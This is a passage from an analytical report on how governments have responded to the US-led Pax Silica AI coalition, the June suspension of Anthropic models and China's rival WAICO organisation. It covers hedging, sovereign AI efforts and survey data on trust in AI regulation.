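The coalition can avoid some of these problems by choosing which benefits carry conditions. It could supply essential medicines through hospitals and charities whether or not a government accepts the offer, and attach conditions only to chips and computing services that the government itself would control. Patients would then not lose treatment because of a decision they could not influence.

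## How have the countries on the receiving end responded?

Few governments have either accepted the American terms in full or rejected them. Most have signed the non-binding texts, complained when Washington acted alone, and kept dealing with China. Their complaints are easy to find because ministers often talk about AI in public. Their actions are better evidence of how they value an offer, but are harder to trace to any one American decision.

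### Allies after the June suspension

Allied leaders reacted within days to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Executive Brief's *Trump orders Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offline* reports that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called it a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but described the limits as a "bad thing". At a G7 meeting, he warned against "non-cooperation between democracies". The Executive Brief seems to be summarising Al Jazeera's coverage, so the gist is more certain than the wording. It also quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, as saying that measures against a shared danger should not discriminate against partners.

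Other politicians wanted their countries to depend less on Washington. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be a mistake to accept the situation without building and diversifying. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, said a country that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", and wanted France to treat AI as it treats nuclear power.

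The G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Later in June, Howard Lutnick reopened access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" that covered American organisations.

The European Union (EU) signed the Pax Silica declaration that same week, while Fable 5 was still switched off. On 1 July, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished, Regnier said the EU wanted more intensive talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The Commission responded to the suspension by asking for more American AI, while refusing to negotiate over its own laws in return. The EU had given up little by signing the declaration, and nothing made in Europe could replace Mythos.

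A. J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and build around the rest. Cohere sells models to governments that want an alternative, so he has an interest in this being true, but his account fits what the EU did.

Japan is closer to Washington on chips and security, but Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told Business Standard that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for lower-risk uses.

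Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia and Singapore were talking to China about AI. The Standard reports that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, agreed to a bilateral dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, while Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, spoke of practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. Neither country broke the declaration, but whether they met the State Department's October condition on rival initiatives depends on how the department interprets it. American officials would find it harder to object to Australia's talks, which concern safety, than to Singapore's interest in joining China's organisation.

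### The Emirati request

The United Arab Emirates has asked to help decide on controls. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios after the June suspension that trusted partners should be "included in the process". Governments could then apply similar standards together, he said, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

This complaint differs from Retailleau's. The UAE already depends on American chips and seems willing to keep doing so, and Sharaf accepted that some technology needs controls. His government has since gained part of what he wanted, because it was one of the ten countries that defined sensitive technology in the San Francisco Declaration. But on the same day, the US Commerce Department published its own rule on remote access to chips, and foreign governments could only comment afterwards, like anyone else.

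### Countries that want both

Some countries hedge by keeping ties with rival blocs to avoid depending on either. Kazakhstan has gone furthest by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO, China's rival organisation. Its government expects investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing from the American side, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. It hopes to gain a voice in setting standards from the Chinese side. Chinese investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

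Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai on 17 July that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence" and that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure, RUSI reports. He opened his speech in Mandarin and sat beside Xi Jinping.

Countries that use both suppliers do so partly as insurance against being cut off. Suppose Washington and Beijing each have a 20 percent chance of cutting a country off within ten years. If the two risks are independent, a country that uses both suppliers has a 4 percent chance of losing both, while a country limited to one has a 20 percent chance of losing it. A demand for exclusivity therefore removes this protection even if the remaining supplier's offer stays the same. The insurance is imperfect, because switching takes time and the two risks may rise together when relations between the powers worsen.

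American officials once seemed relaxed about hedging. In January, Jacob Helberg, who launched Pax Silica, rejected a "purity test" for members, saying it would soon leave the United States with few friends, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). Seven months later, his department had drafted its letter against dual membership. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, says in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that Washington and Beijing have long applied pressure but are now much more willing to do so publicly.

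In Southeast Asia, only Singapore and the Philippines had signed the Pax Silica declaration by the June summit, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica*, whereas at least seven of the region's eleven states have signed the WAICO agreement. Asia Society argues that governments there see joining Pax Silica as a visible bet on Washington that brings no enforceable economic terms. Several preferred binding trade deals with the United States that included provisions on minerals. Malaysia and Cambodia signed such deals in October 2025, and Indonesia did so in February 2026.

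All three then helped to found WAICO, so they had a place in Beijing's organisation as well as a written bargain with Washington, whose AI coalition they had not joined. Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, told reporters that her country should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system".

Singapore joined Pax Silica before any other Southeast Asian country. Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica AI* (2025) cites Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor in Singapore, who expected membership to bring a seat in talks on joint ventures, protection against supply shocks and access to new technology. The American chip rule of November nevertheless put Singapore under the same licence requirement as Malaysia and Indonesia. A government comparing the three could reasonably conclude that signing had gained Singapore little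 protection.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls countries like these swing countries. He thinks China courts them harder because it has to build a coalition, while the United States already has a strong network of allies. These countries have leverage as long as both powers want them as partners and neither can force them to choose.

### India's argument over its own models

India has signed both American declarations and is not among WAICO's founders. The June suspension, which came between the two signatures, strengthened Indian commentators' case for domestic AI. An opinion piece in Mint argued that Washington now treats models, as well as chips, as strategic assets. It called this paradoxical because the United States built its lead partly on foreign talent, and the order also shut out foreign researchers inside American laboratories. In an article on the AI "kill switch" published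 after the same order, Kohli went further and called sovereign AI non-negotiable.

India's government had already begun developing AI at home. In March 2024 it approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about $1.25 billion, and in April 2025 it chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national language model. A single frontier training run might cost $1 billion by 2027, so the programme's budget is too small for a serious attempt at the frontier. It could pay for models that work well in Indian languages, a more modest form of independence that membership of Pax Silica does not prevent.

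India may also gain from China's offer without joining WAICO. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* notes that Xi promised an AI cooperation centre with BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India.

### What WAICO offers

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO a year before its 29 founders, including China, signed the agreement. Reports of its later size differ because governments kept signing. Eight more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37, which The Standard still reported in November. The total had reached 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), and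 the Chinese government still gave that number in November.

These countries have signed the agreement, but each also has to approve it at home. China ratified first. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman called this a sign of China's commitment to preparations for the organisation, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November.

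Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists the founders, and its list matches the names in official reports. Thirteen of the first 37 signatories are African, including Kenya, Ethiopia, Senegal and South Africa. Brazil, Pakistan, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar also signed.

A Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Council may admit non-members as observers. According to RCC, a body for communications regulators, the organisation is supposed to widen access to AI, align technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source software. None of this entitles a country to a particular model or a number of chips.

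The more concrete promises are China's own. China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) lists what Xi pledged to developing countries over five years:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars.
- Cooperation centres with six regional or international groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.
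- An AI weather-warning system, called MAZU, for 30 countries.

The training offer is smaller than it sounds. If only WAICO's 37 other signatories shared the places, each would get about 27 a year, and Xi promised them to developing countries in general, not just to those signatories. But weather warnings could save lives in countries with few computers of their own.

WAICO has delivered almost nothing that outsiders can measure. In November the Chinese government was still talking about getting it running. China's bilateral funding has a longer record. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, counts official Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. At least 40 of these countries have not signed the WAICO agreement, so China has not made membership a condition of this funding. Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh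 are among the leading recipients but are not founding members of WAICO.

### Strings on the Chinese offer

WAICO's supporters present it as an offer without political conditions, and its agreement has drawn no public complaint like the one about the American draft letter. But much of China's appeal rests on models that anyone can download, and Beijing may restrict future ones. By July, officials had spent a month discussing limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times). The limits might cover both closed models and those with published weights.

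Officials had not settled the scope of the rules, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. They might apply only to future models. A country that had already downloaded a Chinese model would keep it, so the disruption would be milder than that of the June suspension, at least at first. Over several years the country would fall behind, as would one that had received a single shipment of American chips.

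China has also exploited its near-monopolies over some critical minerals to retaliate against the United States in their tariff war, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. This gives a recipient some reason to ask what Beijing would do in a dispute with a smaller country.

### China on the American offers

Chinese officials have mostly objected to exclusion and blocs. When the American draft letter leaked in August, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". In October the embassy said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and that "AI should not be owned by major countries".

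Beijing calls the principle behind this digital sovereignty. In a position paper it took to a United Nations meeting in July, China states that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in developing AI, as Stanciuc quotes it. This directly opposes Amodei's plan, which requires members to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression. The principle appeals equally to poor democracies that dislike foreign conditions and to governments that want to watch their dissidents.

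If Beijing does restrict its best models, it will limit the choice that its paper defends. China's statements also don't show how it would answer a serious offer. They respond to an American effort to recruit other countries, while Amodei's 2024 bargain was addressed to China itself, and Washington has not publicly put those terms to Beijing.

### Sharing as another form of dependence

In April 2025, before either bloc existed, Wiaterek and Snoeij criticized benefit-sharing. They expected it to strengthen the concentration of power, because the United States and China hold the leading AI and decide what to share. They compare it with foreign aid used as soft power, but think sharing AI may affect the world order more, because aid recipients can turn to many middle-sized donors, while few middle-sized countries supply AI.

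They also think that developing countries want control over AI for their own development, while advocates of sharing often start from what would help the United States. They concede that such sharing might improve access in the near term, but without giving recipients autonomy or bargaining strength. They cite outer space as one precedent. The United Nations called for its exploration to benefit everyone, yet most developing countries still lag in using space technology and remain exposed to the politics of the major powers.

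They propose bargaining as a remedy. They want researchers to find out which countries have leverage and whether regional alliances could use it together, and they suggest India, OpenAI's second-largest market, as a possible champion. India could demand access to frontier models and the means to develop them at home.

Having many customers gives a country leverage over AI companies, but less over the governments that control exports. OpenAI or Anthropic may badly want Indian users, but the June order showed that a company can lose the right to serve them overnight. Minerals, electricity and military cooperation matter more directly to Washington. The rivalry that Wiaterek and Snoeij feared has also given Kazakhstan and Indonesia two potential suppliers, and so more room to bargain than they would have had with one.

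Writers from Africa and Latin America worried about dependence on foreign technology before anyone proposed an entente. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, argued in 2020 that Western AI is often poorly suited to African problems, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Paola Ricaurte, who works in Mexico, wrote in 2019 that data-centred economies encourage extraction and cultural exclusion. On both views, cheap access to an American or Chinese model could make matters worse.

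The Egyptian outlet Al Manassa describes a more practical trade-off. Countries that rely on American infrastructure may face export controls and limits on dealing with Chinese companies, while China offers open models, training and help with infrastructure. The outlet weighs the two powers' terms but does not consider whether either will leave the country more independent.

### What the public thinks

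In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 32,000 adults in 25 countries and asked whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Yet the EU has the least to offer of the three, if The Korea Times is right that it holds about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

Opinion may since have moved towards China. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that recent Pew results show people in middle-income countries becoming more positive and trusting towards China on AI and its regulation, but gave no figures. Even a large shift could have several causes, including cheap Chinese models, so it cannot be attributed solely to the June suspension. Views on regulation are also weak evidence of whether people expect a supplier to keep its service running.

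### The standards recipients apply

Four demands recur in what governments have said, and their actions support some of them better than others.

| Standard | What governments have said | What they have done | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Carney and the European Commission objected to the June suspension | The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration and sought more access | Strong for words, weak for actions |
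| Voice | The UAE asked to help decide on controls; Kazakhstan wants a say in standards | Ten countries agreed on a definition of sensitive technology; 38 signed the WAICO agreement | Moderate, since neither forum has decided much |
| Freedom to keep other partners | Indonesia wants to be part of both systems | Kazakhstan joined both; Australia and Singapore kept talking to Beijing | Strong |
| Local capacity | Tokayev rejects being only a consumer | India funds its own models; Kazakhstan is building data centres | Strong, but much of it would have happened anyway |

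Reliability may matter more to governments than their actions suggest. A finance ministry that switched its tax software to a published model in July would not have announced it, and large contracts take years to move to a new supplier. Alternatively, governments may have complained loudly and then decided that a 19-day interruption was tolerable. Outside observers cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

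Countries' demand for a say has produced the widest range of responses. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Signing an agreement in Shanghai does not guarantee a country influence there either. Its influence will depend on how the Council works once it meets, and on whether a member can win a decision that China opposes.
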